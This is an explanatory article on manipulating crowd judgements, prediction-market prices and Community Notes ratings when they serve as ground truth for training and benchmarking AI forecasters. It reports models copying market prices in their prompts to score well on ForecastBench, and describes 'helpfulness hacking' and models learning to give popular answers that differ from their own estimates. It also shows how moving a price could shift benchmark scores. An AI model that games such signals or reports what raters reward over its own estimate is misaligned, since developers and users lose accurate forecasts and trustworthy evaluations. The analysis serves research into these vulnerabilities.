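# How easily can crowd judgements, prediction markets and Community Notes be manipulated when they define truth for AI?

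## Crowd judgements as a standard of truth for AI

A crowd signal is a single number or verdict that a platform computes from many people's votes, ratings or trades. Examples include the share of users who prefer one chatbot answer to another, the price of a bet on an election, and the "helpful" status of a fact-checking note under a social media post. Developers of artificial intelligence use such signals to train and grade language models, the systems behind chatbots. The signal then serves as ground truth, the answer that counts as correct in training or evaluation, whether or not it is. Anyone who can move the signal can therefore, in principle, change what a model learns or how good it appears to be. How much money or effort this takes, and how much of the change reaches the model, depends on the kind of signal and exactly how a developer uses it.

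### Why developers ask a crowd

In mathematics and programming, a machine can often check the answer, by running a proof checker or a program's tests. Most questions people ask a chatbot, such as how to describe a disputed event fairly, can't be checked this way. Levy (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, places forecasting in between, because a question about the future has no answer when the model responds but will eventually get one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the gold standard for such questions, which is to collect forecasts and score them after the events have happened. For a presidential election, the wait can run to years, whereas the crowd's current estimate can be downloaded today with almost no effort.

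Developers also have reason to use crowd judgements because single outcomes are noisy. A forecaster who puts the chance of rolling a six at one in six is exactly right, but the forecast will look wrong by some margin whether or not a six comes up. A crowd's probability is a steadier target, provided the crowd is roughly right.

Crowd judgements are used for disputed claims partly to gain legitimacy. Li, De and colleagues (2025) observe in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that large parts of the public distrust professional fact-checkers. They attribute trust in Community Notes to the people who rate the notes, regardless of who wrote them.

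### Truthfulness, honesty and the Brier score

Truthfulness means saying what is true. Honesty means saying what one believes, which can differ from what is true. Suppose a model has learned medicine from an outdated textbook and recommends a drug that doctors have since abandoned. If that recommendation matches the model's own best estimate, it is honest and untruthful. Suppose instead that a model's internal estimate favours an unpopular answer, but training has taught it to give the popular one because raters reward it. That is dishonest, even on the occasions when the popular answer happens to be correct. (Whether a language model has beliefs in the full sense is a separate dispute; an internal estimate that also guides its other answers is enough for the distinction.)

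Crowd members see a model's answer but not its internal estimate of what is true. They can grade the answer's truthfulness only as well as they know the truth, and they cannot grade its honesty, which depends on whether it matches that estimate. Where the crowd is mistaken, a model with a more accurate estimate gets a higher grade by not reporting it.

Scoring rules offer a partial remedy in forecasting. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the answer the grader uses, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% for rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. If the forecaster believes the chance is 70%, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would worsen it to 0.25, the same score a forecaster gets by answering 50% to everything. Statisticians call a rule strictly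 proper if reporting one's actual belief gives the best expected score and any other report gives a worse one. Such a rule removes the incentive to be dishonest but doesn't detect dishonesty.

That protection depends on scoring forecasts against what actually happened. If a crowd's price replaces the outcome, forecasters do best by reporting the price they expect the crowd to show. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% but expects the market to stand at 90% should say 90%, whether the market got there through good information or manipulation.

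### Votes, prices and bridging ratings

The simplest crowd signal is a vote between two options. For example, a chatbot shows a user two drafts of the same cover letter, and the user clicks the one they prefer. Records of many such choices are called preference data. Each click records which answer the user preferred, not whether it was accurate, so a wrong answer can win because it is better written.

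In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. On Polymarket, which uses real money, a "yes" share on "Will the bill pass by June?" pays 100 cents if the bill passes by then and nothing otherwise. Readers take a price of 62 cents to mean that the crowd sees a 62% chance of passage. Sites such as Metaculus collect forecasts without real-money trading and publish an aggregate, which developers use in the same way as a market price.

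Community Notes, which the social network X launched in 2021, lets users propose notes on posts and rate other people's notes. For example, if a post presents a picture of a flooded street as this morning's news, a user might propose a note saying that the picture is eight years old. X scores the note with a bridging algorithm, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree and discounts support that a shared viewpoint already explains. A simple majority of "helpful" ratings is therefore not enough to get the note published. Meta has since brought Community Notes to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Li and colleagues list similar efforts at YouTube and TikTok.

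### Deployed: preference training and ForecastBench

Preference training is the oldest and most widespread of the uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn high predicted ratings. According to Li and colleagues, the preferences usually come from a small group of labelers choosing between pairs of answers. Each choice has wide influence because the reward model extrapolates from it to many answers that nobody rated.

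ForecastBench, a public benchmark of AI forecasting run by the Forecasting Research Institute, grades some forecasts against crowd estimates. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) set out the original design in *ForecastBench*. Some questions came from databases on topics such as prices and conflicts. The others, called "market questions", came from Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and a forecasting programme at the research organisation RAND. Until the event in a market question was settled, the benchmark scored forecasts against the platform's crowd estimate from the previous day, with an update every night. After that, it scored them against the outcome. Karger and colleagues reasoned that crowd forecasts approach the truth as the deadline nears, and that they would otherwise have to leave most questions unscored. The rule still stood in slides they showed at a conference in April 2025.

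Under that rule, moving the price directly changed the provisional grade. If a model forecast 70% and the crowd's price was also 70%, the model got a perfect score of 0. If the crowd's price was 90%, the same forecast scored 0.04, and a rival that had forecast 90% got the perfect score instead. The harm lasted only until the event was settled, when the outcome replaced the price.

The present rules are different. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, announced a score that adjusts for the difficulty of each question, so that entrants who answered different questions can share one ranking. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula for market questions. With *f* for the forecast, *m* for the market price and *o* for the outcome (1 or 0), the adjusted score is

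(*f* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)² + the average difficulty of the questions.

The market's Brier score thus serves as the measure of how hard a question was. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the result as a Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) define this index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% to every question scores 50. They first presented the index as strictly proper but withdrew that claim in an addendum.

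Judging by the benchmark's public code and scores, open questions appear to have stopped counting by August 2026, so the live market price no longer stood in for the truth. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of the code, recomputed the market score of the superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) from their 57 settled questions alone and got 75.58, against a published 75.6.

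The market price still enters the grade through the difficulty term. If an event happens and the market stood at 70% on the day the forecasts were due, the formula subtracts 0.09. If a manipulator (a participant who trades to move the signal, not to report a belief) had held the price at 50% that day, the formula would subtract 0.25, and everyone who answered the question would score 0.16 better. Entrants who faced the same questions would keep their order, but ForecastBench also ranks entrants who answered in different years, and the gain would affect those comparisons. Averaged over 57 questions, the gain is about 0.003, roughly a sixth of the 0.0173 by which the superforecasters beat the market.

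Models on the "Tournament" leaderboard, unlike those on the "Baseline" leaderboard, are also given the market price in the question, usually one about ten days old. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. The answers of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Better evidence comes from ForecastBench, which ran its own test models twice on identical questions, with and without the price. By Dominus's calculation, they scored 51.5 on the index without it and 68.1 with it, and 29 of 30 runs improved. Copying the price would have scored 70.93.

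None of this involved a false price, but a model that stays within half a percentage point of the number it is given would presumably follow a wrong number too. Taking prices out of the prompt may not help for long, since Bastani and colleagues expect capable models to look up the markets on their own. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment suspects that entrants already do. The suspicion is reasonable, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in the answer.

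These scores are now used to judge whether AI can match superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that an AI system had for the first time ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. It also announced a new round of human forecasts for the fall, because the existing ones dated from 2024. Prophet Arena, another forecasting benchmark, uses market prices more cautiously. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) treats the market as a reference forecaster that indicates how predictable an event was at a given moment, and uses the actual outcome as the truth.

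### Experimental: market prices as a training reward

Levy went further and trained models to match market prices. Levy gave small models from Alibaba's open Qwen family a short news summary for each of the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume, and rewarded them for stating probabilities close to the current price. On the thesis's measure, where 0 is the best possible score, the smallest model's score rose from −1.66 to −0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, scored −0.62 on the same questions.

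That result shows that the small model learned to agree with Polymarket, because both training and testing measured closeness to the market. Whether the model came closer to the truth than Claude depends on whether Polymarket did. A manipulated price would have gone unnoticed in both stages, and any model that had learned the distortion would have scored higher.

Levy's argument for prices over outcomes rests largely on a simulation in which a model trained on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In the version representing prices, the reward compared the model's reply with the correct answer. In the version representing outcomes, the correct answer set the percentage chance of a weighted coin flip, and the reward compared the reply with the result of the flip, much as a forecaster learns only whether an event happened. Accuracy was about 75% with prices and 65% with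 outcomes, while a model rewarded only for the format of its reply reached 67.5%. At this small scale, then, training on outcomes worked less well than rewarding format alone. However, the simulation supplied exactly correct probabilities, which no market does. In a note of October 2026, Levy added that the outcome-based runs had lacked a correction now known to improve calibration, and that this weakens those results.

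Other work suggests that outcomes can work as a training signal. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports a 35-billion-parameter model that learned to research and forecast prediction-market questions, with settled outcomes as its reward. Its calibration error fell by 31%. Such a reward does not use the market price, but whoever settles the bets still decides what the model learns.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, propose training on both market prices and actual outcomes. They argue that prices are the better guide when the training data contain few similar events, because a single outcome is mostly luck. As the number of similar events grows, the luck averages out but the crowd's errors remain, so outcomes become the better guide. They add that a model trained on prices alone will struggle to surpass the market.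 As a precedent they cite a scheme by Danny Halawi and colleagues that accepted any forecast within 15 points of the price in the direction of the outcome. For example, if the market was at 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct. Lee and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to markets with few participants. Their concern is noise, but these markets are also the natural target for a manipulator, because a small trade moves the price.

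Training on market prices is still rare. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists eighteen ways of adapting language models to forecasting, and only one uses the market price as the reward.

### Proposed: reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, propose that language models write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. The ratings would then be used to train the models, a process they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. In their sketch, a reward model predicts how different types of users would rate a draft note. A program uses those predictions to calculate the note's expected helpfulness score, discounting agreement that comes from shared viewpoint, and this score serves as the reward. Unlike in ordinary preference training, a note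 that pleases only one large camp would earn little reward.

They warn that if raters' sense of helpfulness departs from accuracy, a model trained on their ratings may learn to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that are false, which they call "helpfulness hacking". They also expect a simple version of the reward to produce bland notes that offend nobody. Both problems could arise even if all the raters were sincere. A group that rated strategically could do damage in two ways, because its ratings would help decide which notes appear and would also shape the model that writes future notes.

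### Where a signal can be bent

The obvious targets for manipulation are the inputs, which are votes, ratings and trades. A manipulator can buy shares, recruit friends or run many fake accounts that appear to belong to different people.

The aggregation rule turns those inputs into one number. An outsider can study the rule and supply the pattern of inputs it gives too much weight, and an insider can change the rule itself.

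Resolution is the official decision on what happened, which settles the bets. A person, data feed or voting system, called an oracle, makes this decision. On some platforms, holders of a digital token vote on disputed cases. A wrong resolution marks a correct forecast as wrong in every dataset that copies the resolution.

Finally, people can manipulate the event itself. Someone who has bet on whether a company will announce a product by Friday, and who has a say over the announcement, can make the bet come true. This case is unusual because the resulting label is accurate. The model learns a true fact about an event that somebody altered to win a bet.

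The uses differ in which of these places matter to them.

| Use | Status | What serves as the standard | Where it is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Deployed | People's choices between answers | Inputs, aggregation rule |
| ForecastBench market questions | Deployed | The outcome, with the price as measure of difficulty | All four |
| Market price as reward | Experimental | The price on the day of collection | Inputs and aggregation rule; the other two only through what traders expect |
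| Settled market questions as reward | Experimental | The official resolution | Resolution, event |
| Community feedback | Proposed | Predicted ratings across viewpoints | Inputs, aggregation rule |

### Who might bend it, and at what price

A rich manipulator influences the result by changing the inputs, and pays for each attempt. In a market, that money goes to whoever takes the other side of the trade, so a false price gives other traders a reason to bet against it.

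Partisans don't need a budget to distort crowd judgements. Partisan traders bet according to political loyalty, and partisan raters mark down notes that embarrass their own side. Their beliefs may be sincere, which makes this behaviour hard to police because there is no false identity to uncover and often no plan. One partisan changes little, but many thousands who lean the same way can shift the crowd's judgement without any of them intending to.

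The platform's owner can change the rule, the list of eligible raters or the wording of a question without altering the inputs, at almost no direct cost. Owners are restrained mostly by the chance that someone will notice, which depends on what they publish. Dominus could recompute ForecastBench's scores because the institute releases its code and data. Outsiders cannot run the same check on preference data held inside a private company.

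Manipulation resistance is how much it costs to move a signal by a given amount for a given time. This cost means little until it is compared with what the manipulator stands to gain. Suppose that keeping the price in a small prediction market ten points too high for one day costs $2,000 in expected losses. That would deter a prankster, but not a firm that expects a better benchmark score to win it a million-dollar contract.

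How long a price stays distorted deserves as much attention as how far it moves. Levy's training run used one price per question, collected at one moment. ForecastBench now takes one price when it builds the question set and another on the day forecasts are due. A distortion that fades within hours is harmless to someone who follows the market all month, but fully effective if the developer's program collects the price during those hours. The older nightly scoring was less vulnerable to brief distortions because each new price replaced the last.

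Using a signal as ground truth for AI gives people more reason to manipulate it, but doesn't by itself make manipulation harder. In a prediction market, for example, a trader who corrects a false price earns the same profit whether or not a model is learning from that price.

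## Theory: what it should cost to move a crowd signal

Traders who bet against a manipulated market price can profit from the manipulator's losses, which gives economists a general reason to expect manipulation to fail. The further the price strays, the more these traders can earn by pushing it back. With votes and ratings, people who are wrong lose no money, and nobody earns any by outvoting them.

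How well this protects a market depends on the other traders. If they are well informed, well funded and hard to fool, manipulation should do little harm and may even help. Models that relax these assumptions predict lasting distortions.

### What a push costs

An automated market maker is a program that always stands ready to trade "yes" and "no" shares at a price it works out from a formula. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, describe the formula behind Manifold markets that open at 50%. The program keeps a reserve of each kind of share. The price of a yes share is the number of no shares divided by the total, so equal reserves mean a price of 50%. When someone spends $100 on yes shares, the program adds 100 shares of each kind to its reserves, then hands over enough yes shares to bring the product of the two reserves back to its earlier value. (Manifold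 has its own currency; dollars keep the example simple.)

Suppose the program holds 1,000 yes and 1,000 no shares, and a winning share pays $1. To raise the price to 60%, a manipulator must spend about $225. The program then holds about 1,225 no shares and 816 yes shares, and the manipulator has 408 yes shares, bought at an average of 55 cents each. If the true chance of yes is 50%, those shares are worth $204 on average, so the expected loss is about $21.

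| Price after the push | Stake | Yes shares bought | Expected loss if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $106 | 201 | $5 |
| 60% | $225 | 408 | $21 |
| 75% | $732 | 1,155 | $155 |
| 90% | $2,000 | 2,667 | $667 |

Doubling the push from five points to ten roughly quadruples the loss. The cost is also proportional to the reserves, so if the program held 10,000 shares of each kind, every stake and loss in the table would be ten times as large.

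These figures assume that nobody trades back before the bet settles, so the manipulator's loss goes to whoever funded the reserves. Suppose instead that another trader knows the true chance is 50% and buys "no" shares until the price returns to that level. This trader spends about $184 and can expect to gain $21, the amount the manipulator expects to lose. To restore the false price, the manipulator must spend another $225 and expect to lose another $21. Holding a false price against repeated correction therefore costs far more than moving it once.

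In a thin market, though, the reward for correcting a price is small. An expected $21 won't pay for an afternoon of research, and about $16 of it comes from the first five points of the correction, so the last few points are hardly worth anyone's time. A quick manipulator may also avoid the loss. Fees aside, the program will buy the 408 shares back for the same $225 if nobody else has traded since. If the false price only has to last until a developer's program has collected it, the main cost is the possible loss if someone reacts first.

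### How a manipulator could make prices more accurate

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adapts a standard model of trading, published by the economist Albert Kyle in 1985, to argue that manipulators can improve a market. In Kyle's model, an informed trader knows something about what the asset is worth, while "noise traders" buy and sell for unrelated reasons. Market makers see only the total of all orders and set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value given that total. Because heavy buying might reflect either good news or noise, they raise the price less than they would if they were sure the news was good.

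In this model, noise makes information profitable because it disguises the informed trader's orders. With a single informed trader, doubling the typical size of the noise trades doubles that trader's expected profit. The price stays equally accurate because the informed trader also trades twice as much. Accuracy improves if the extra profit leads more people to do research, or the same people to do more.

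Hanson and Oprea added a trader who cares about the price itself. This manipulator wants the price to match a target, and its dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between them. Other traders know the manipulator exists but are unsure of its target. Under these conditions, the average target has no effect on prices, and greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average.

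Suppose everyone expects a campaign to buy 1,000 shares to make its candidate look strong. Market makers then subtract 1,000 from net purchases before inferring any news from them. If the campaign buys exactly 1,000 shares, the price ends up where it would have been without the campaign. If it buys nothing, the price falls, because the missing orders look like selling by someone with bad news. Only the unexpected part of the campaign's trading moves the price, and like any other noise trading, that part loses money on average to informed traders.

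The result is about average accuracy. In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson grants that a particular attempt to push a price can succeed if others think the buyer may know something and can't tell how eager the buyer is to manipulate. He claims that prices are more accurate on average over all the cases in which someone might have wanted to push them, and he calls this a reasonable presumption but not "an absolute guarantee". Average accuracy is what matters to a developer who trains on thousands of markets, but that is much less reassuring for a benchmark with 57 settled questions, or for anyone who relies on one price at one moment.

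### Whether informed traders turn up

Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on some people knowing, or being able to find out, that the manipulator's price is wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), modelled traders who could put effort into gathering information and could be somewhat irrational. It also assumed that traders were risk neutral, meaning that they cared only about their average winnings and not about how much the results might vary.

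There is good evidence that informed traders exist on at least one large platform. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. They found that trades that appeared to carry information moved prices more in markets tied to a single name than in broad-based ones. They also found that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". These bettors' losses help cover what market makers lose to better-informed traders, which is close to the subsidy that Hanson and Oprea describe. But these aggregate results don't establish that an informed trader is watching any given small market.

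Theory also suggests which traders will do the research. In Siemroth's (2014) model of election markets, traders decide whether to acquire information. The incentive is strongest for those with the most money and for those whose opinion is already close to the price. This partly supports the optimistic view, since traders who bet large sums may be well informed. However, traders with extreme opinions have less reason to check them, and the incentive does not apply if the best-funded trader wants to move the price rather than profit from it.

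### Whether they have the money and will risk it

Knowing that a price is wrong doesn't help a trader with $50 to correct a market in which someone else has staked $50,000. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out what a price represents when traders have limited money and dislike risk. In their basic case, traders have "log utility", under which halving one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps. A trader with wealth *w* who believes the probability is *q*, and who faces a price *p*, then wants to buy

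*w* (*q* − *p*) / (*p* (1 − *p*)) shares,

where a negative number means betting on "no". The market settles at the price where bets on the two sides cancel out. That price is the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that this weighting can be an advantage if traders with a good record grow richer over time. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) accept that past performance affects how much people have to bet, but note that those with the most money need not be the best informed. They also see no clear reason why the biases of opposing partisans should cancel out exactly.

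Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) apply the same logic to manipulation in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*. They built an agent-based model, in which simulated traders follow simple rules, and had 100 traders bet on an election over 100 rounds. In every round, each trader received a noisy reading of true public opinion. The researchers then added a "whale", a trader with a large share of all the money who always valued the contract ten points too high. They varied the whale's share and ran each version 100 times.

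They also derived a formula for where the price comes to rest:

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error about the value.

A whale with 40% of the money and a ten-point error thus moves the price by four points. Smart and colleagues conclude that a whale needs about 40% of the capital to cause meaningful error, which in their set-up is 67 times the other traders' average budget. They call this evidence of considerable resilience.

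That threshold depends as much on the assumed whale as on the market. By the same formula, a whale who keeps buying as if a contract worth 50 cents were worth 90 would cause the same four-point error with only 10% of the money in the market. Because the formula uses shares of the money, the amount a whale needs grows with the market. Holding 40% takes about $3,300 if everyone else has $5,000 between them, and about $33 million if they have $50 million.

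The simulated traders were also unusually well informed. An individual reading was typically off by about 22 points, but the average of 100 independent readings would be off by only about two, and a new set arrived every round. Few real markets get so much independent information. When traders bet on whether a government will fall next year, for example, most of them see the same few news stories, so averaging removes less of their error.

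It is less clear how long the distortion lasts. Smart and colleagues call it temporary, and in their simulations well-informed traders made money when a whale was present. But the formula describes an equilibrium, in which the error persists as long as the whale keeps the same share of the money and the same valuation. The whale also used little strategy. It overvalued the contract, ignored the effect of its own orders on the price and did not try to time its trades.

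Rasooly and Rozzi show that a manipulated price can stay distorted even when the manipulation changes no trader's beliefs. They simulated the market maker described above, with the same reserves of 1,000 and 1,000. Eleven traders each had 100 units of money, and their estimates of the event's probability ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. After the market had settled at 50%, an outsider bought enough yes shares to lift the price to 55%. In each period after that, one randomly chosen trader adjusted their bets. Every trader had a reason to push the price down. Those who still thought the event more likely than the price implied cut their yes holdings, and the rest bought more no shares or switched to them. Even so, the price moved only about 40% of the way back to 50% on average over 10,000 runs, which would leave it near 53%.

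The traders in that baseline had fixed beliefs, so they did not mistake the outsider's push for news. But they had only 1,100 units between them and were too risk-averse to bet it all against a price that was a few points too high. When Rasooly and Rozzi raised the number of traders to 61, the price recovered faster and further, because there was more money to bet against the outsider.

### Whether they mistake the push for news

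A trader who sees a price jump has to decide whether somebody has learned something. Rasooly and Rozzi represent this with a learning rate, λ, between 0 and 1. A trader who previously believed *q* and now sees the price *p* adopts the belief

λ*p* + (1 − λ)*q*.

With a learning rate of 0.2, a trader who thought the chance was 40% and sees a price of 55% moves to 43%. The trader still bets against the high price, but less heavily. At a learning rate of 1, all traders adopt the current price as their belief, and the manipulator's push never fades. The price is especially hard to move when traders agree at the start, for example when they all believe 50%, because they then all bet against the manipulator.

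Markets should therefore be easier to manipulate when traders have few other sources of information, because a trader who can look up a separate forecast of the same event has less need to learn from the price. Rasooly and Rozzi later tested this prediction in live markets.

Traders learn from one another's trading in both models. But Hanson and Oprea's traders know a manipulator may be present and discount what they see by the right amount, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi's apply the same learning rate to every price. Which model fits better probably depends on the market. Traders in a presidential election market have good reason to suspect that partisans are trying to move the price, but in an obscure market on a software release date, a sudden move looks more like leaked information. Small pushes may also last longer because, as Rasooly and Rozzi suggest, they leave a price that still looks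 plausible.

Smart and colleagues found a weaker effect when they let traders follow the price, which they call herding. When a whale held 30% of the money, light or moderate herding barely changed how fast the market recovered. When traders relied on the price alone, it oscillated and the error faded more slowly. These results probably differ from Rasooly and Rozzi's because Smart and colleagues' traders keep receiving new information about the truth, so someone who learns partly from a false price in one round gets a new reading in the next. Rasooly and Rozzi's traders have only their original opinions and the price.

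The case for self-correction also assumes that a manipulator can't influence how the bet is settled. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analyses bets that depend on the price of an asset the bettor can also trade. In this model, the manipulator profits at the expense of uninformed bettors, and the asset's closing price becomes less informative. Both effects shrink when the contract runs longer.

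### Traders with something to gain outside the market

Trading losses deter a manipulator only if gains outside the market don't make up for them. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, gives the example of a health agency that uses a market's forecast of the coming flu season to decide how much vaccine to buy. A vaccine manufacturer has private information about the season but profits from a high forecast. In the paper's model, the manufacturer trades first. A second trader sees that trade, adds their own information and sets the final price.

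If everyone knows about the manufacturer's interest, the second trader will be suspicious of a high price. This hurts the manufacturer when it has real news of a bad season, because the second trader will doubt it. Chen and colleagues prove that the manufacturer can often solve this problem by overpaying.

Suppose the manufacturer's information puts the chance of a widespread outbreak at either 60% or 40%, and each extra point on the final price brings it 0.01 units of outside profit. If it believes 40% but moves the price to 60%, it expects to lose 0.08 units in the market and gain 0.20 outside if the second trader believes the price. Lying is therefore profitable, so a price of 60% convinces nobody. If the manufacturer believed 40% and moved the price to about 71%, it would lose in the market the whole 0.20 it could gain outside, whereas if it believed 60% it would lose only 0.025. The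 second trader can therefore infer from a price of 71% that the manufacturer believes 60%, and moves the price back to 60%. The final price is then right, but anyone who recorded it between the two trades would have got 71%.

This solution isn't always available. Under some combinations of outside profit and prior information, no trade the manufacturer would be willing to make can prove that its news is real, so some information is inevitably lost. Even when the solution is available, there are other stable patterns of behaviour in which the manufacturer makes the same trade whatever it knows, which also loses some of its information. Chen and colleagues give several reasons to think the informative pattern is more natural.

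The problem is worse when other traders don't know whether the first trader has an outside interest. A disinterested trader with bad news about the season will move the price to 60%, and so will a manufacturer that has good news and wants to hide it, so the second trader cannot tell them apart. Chen and colleagues prove that if the possible outside profit is large enough, no pattern of trading distinguishes these two cases, even if everyone knows exactly how likely the first trader is to have such an interest.

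Hanson and Oprea found that uncertainty about a manipulator could help, but in the flu market it does damage. The results are compatible because the two models differ in who can get the relevant information. In Hanson and Oprea's model, other people can go and find it, and the chance to profit from the manipulator's losses gives them a reason to. In the flu market, only the manipulator can get one piece of the information, so if it stays silent or misleads others, no reward can get them to supply it. Markets about company decisions or product launches are often closer to the flu case, because the people who know most tend to work for the company.

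A manipulator may even recover its losses in another market. Chen and colleagues describe a model by Dimitrov and Sami in which a trader misleads someone in one market, then profits by correcting that person's mistake in a related market. A market's reputation adds another motive. Rothschild and Sethi observe that the more accurate people believe a market is, the more a wealthy partisan can gain by moving it.

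### Counting heads and counting money

How a platform combines people's estimates also determines what a manipulator needs to buy. Suppose a hundred people with equal wealth give estimates spread evenly from 0.40 to 0.60. The mean, the median (the middle estimate) and the wealth-weighted price are all 0.50. Ten manipulators then join and answer 1.0.

The mean rises to about 0.545 because each new manipulator's answer counts as much as anyone else's and is far from the rest. The median rises only to about 0.51 because it depends on how many answers are above the middle, not how far above they are. The manipulators would have moved it just as much by answering 0.61. The market price equals the mean if the manipulators are no richer than the others, and reaches 0.75 if they hold half of all the money.

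| Who joins the hundred, all answering 1.0 | Mean | Median | Wealth-weighted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people with average wealth | 0.545 | 0.51 | 0.545 |
| Ten people who hold half of all the money | 0.545 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| One person with average wealth, using 150 fake accounts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.505 |

The 0.75 depends on the assumption of log utility, which makes honest traders bet cautiously. At that price, an honest trader who thinks the probability is 0.50 bets only a third of their money on "no", while the manipulators bet everything. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also discuss economist Charles Manski's model, in which traders are indifferent to risk and bet all their money whenever they disagree with the price. The price is then a percentile of beliefs, so it behaves somewhat like a median. In the example it would settle at about 0.57, even though the manipulators hold half the money.

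Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that these differences between models are usually small, within about a percentage point when beliefs are moderately spread out. But they warn that this may not hold when beliefs form two separate clusters, a pattern that a group of determined manipulators produces.

Fake accounts defeat head counts because every account gets the same weight, however little it cost to create. One person needs 100 accounts answering 1.0 to raise the mean to 0.75. The median stays within the honest range of 0.40 to 0.60 with up to 99 fake accounts, but jumps to 1.0 with 101. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so the owner can reuse the accounts on the next question unless the platform detects them.

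In a market, splitting the same money among 150 accounts gives a trader no extra influence, because the bets add up to the same total. But a wealthy trader can still distort the price, because influence depends on money. A trader with half the capital has as much weight as everyone else combined, whether or not that trader knows anything. Losses on bad bets reduce what the trader can spend next time, unless outside income replaces them.

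Charging for accounts, or requiring a phone number for each, makes a head count harder to rig but also gives wealth more influence over the result. At $5 per account, lifting the mean to 0.75 would cost $500, and moving the median to 1.0 would cost $505. That may be too much for a hobbyist to spend on one question, but a company with a product to promote could easily afford it.

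## Laboratory markets with paid manipulators

In a laboratory market, experimenters decide what an asset is worth and who knows what about it, so they can work out what an accurate price would be. They can also pay some participants to distort that price and watch what they do, whereas real manipulators usually work in secret. In the early experiments, manipulators had little effect on prices. When later researchers gave them stronger motives, and in one case far more money, prices became much less informative.

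### Paying half the traders to raise the price

Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter ran one of the early experiments, reported in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006). They borrowed their market from a 1988 study by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder. An asset pays one of three amounts, chosen at random. Half the traders learn one amount it will not pay, and the rest learn the other. No trader knows the right amount alone, but two with different clues could work it out together. If trading combines what the traders know, the price should settle at the right amount.

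Ninety-six students traded in eight sessions of twelve. In four of the sessions, six of the twelve traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price. Those six bid higher, but final prices were no less accurate than in the other four sessions, because the traders without a bonus allowed for the upward bias and offset it.

They could do this because they knew which way the manipulators wanted to push the price. The manipulators also had a reason to hold back. All six gained from a higher price no matter who did the costly buying, so each would have preferred to leave it to the others.

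However, the prices were not very accurate to begin with. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, list this experiment among several in which prices strayed substantially from the true value. A manipulator can't do much harm to a price that contains little information, so the finding that accuracy did not fall is weaker evidence that markets resist manipulation than it seems.

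### Misleading people who only watch

A manipulator often wants to fool someone outside the market who relies on its price. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) tested this by adding observers who could not trade. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader got a private clue that was right two times in three. Observers saw the market but no clues, and earned a fixed sum if they guessed the value correctly. In some sessions, manipulators shared a target of 0 or 100, chosen regardless of the true value. As well as their trading profits, they earned a bonus that grew with the share of observers who guessed the target.

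Prices only partly combined the traders' clues, but observers still did better than chance. The manipulators tried to move prices, but Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that observers became less accurate.

That test could have missed a lot of damage. An observer who is 90% sure of an answer makes the same guess as one who is 60% sure, so a manipulator could have lowered the observers' confidence without changing their guesses. Anyone who uses the price itself as a probability, as a developer training a forecasting model might, would still have been affected.

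### A robot that buys regardless

Human manipulators may hold back for fear of losing money. Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, avoided this problem by using a robot. Their 432 students traded in 36 sessions, and the robot took part in half of the sessions. The asset was worth 125, 375 or 525. Early in each five-minute round, the robot bought ten of the students' 48 shares, whatever the asset was worth, and later sold them along with four of its own. Students knew that an uninformed robot was trading but not what it was programmed to do.

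Veiga and Vorsatz compared average prices with and without the robot in nine situations, which combined the three values with three ways of distributing information. They found a significant difference in only one, where four traders knew the exact value and the asset was worth 125. The robot raised the average price there from 234 to 303. By the last trade, the price was 237 with the robot and 213 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

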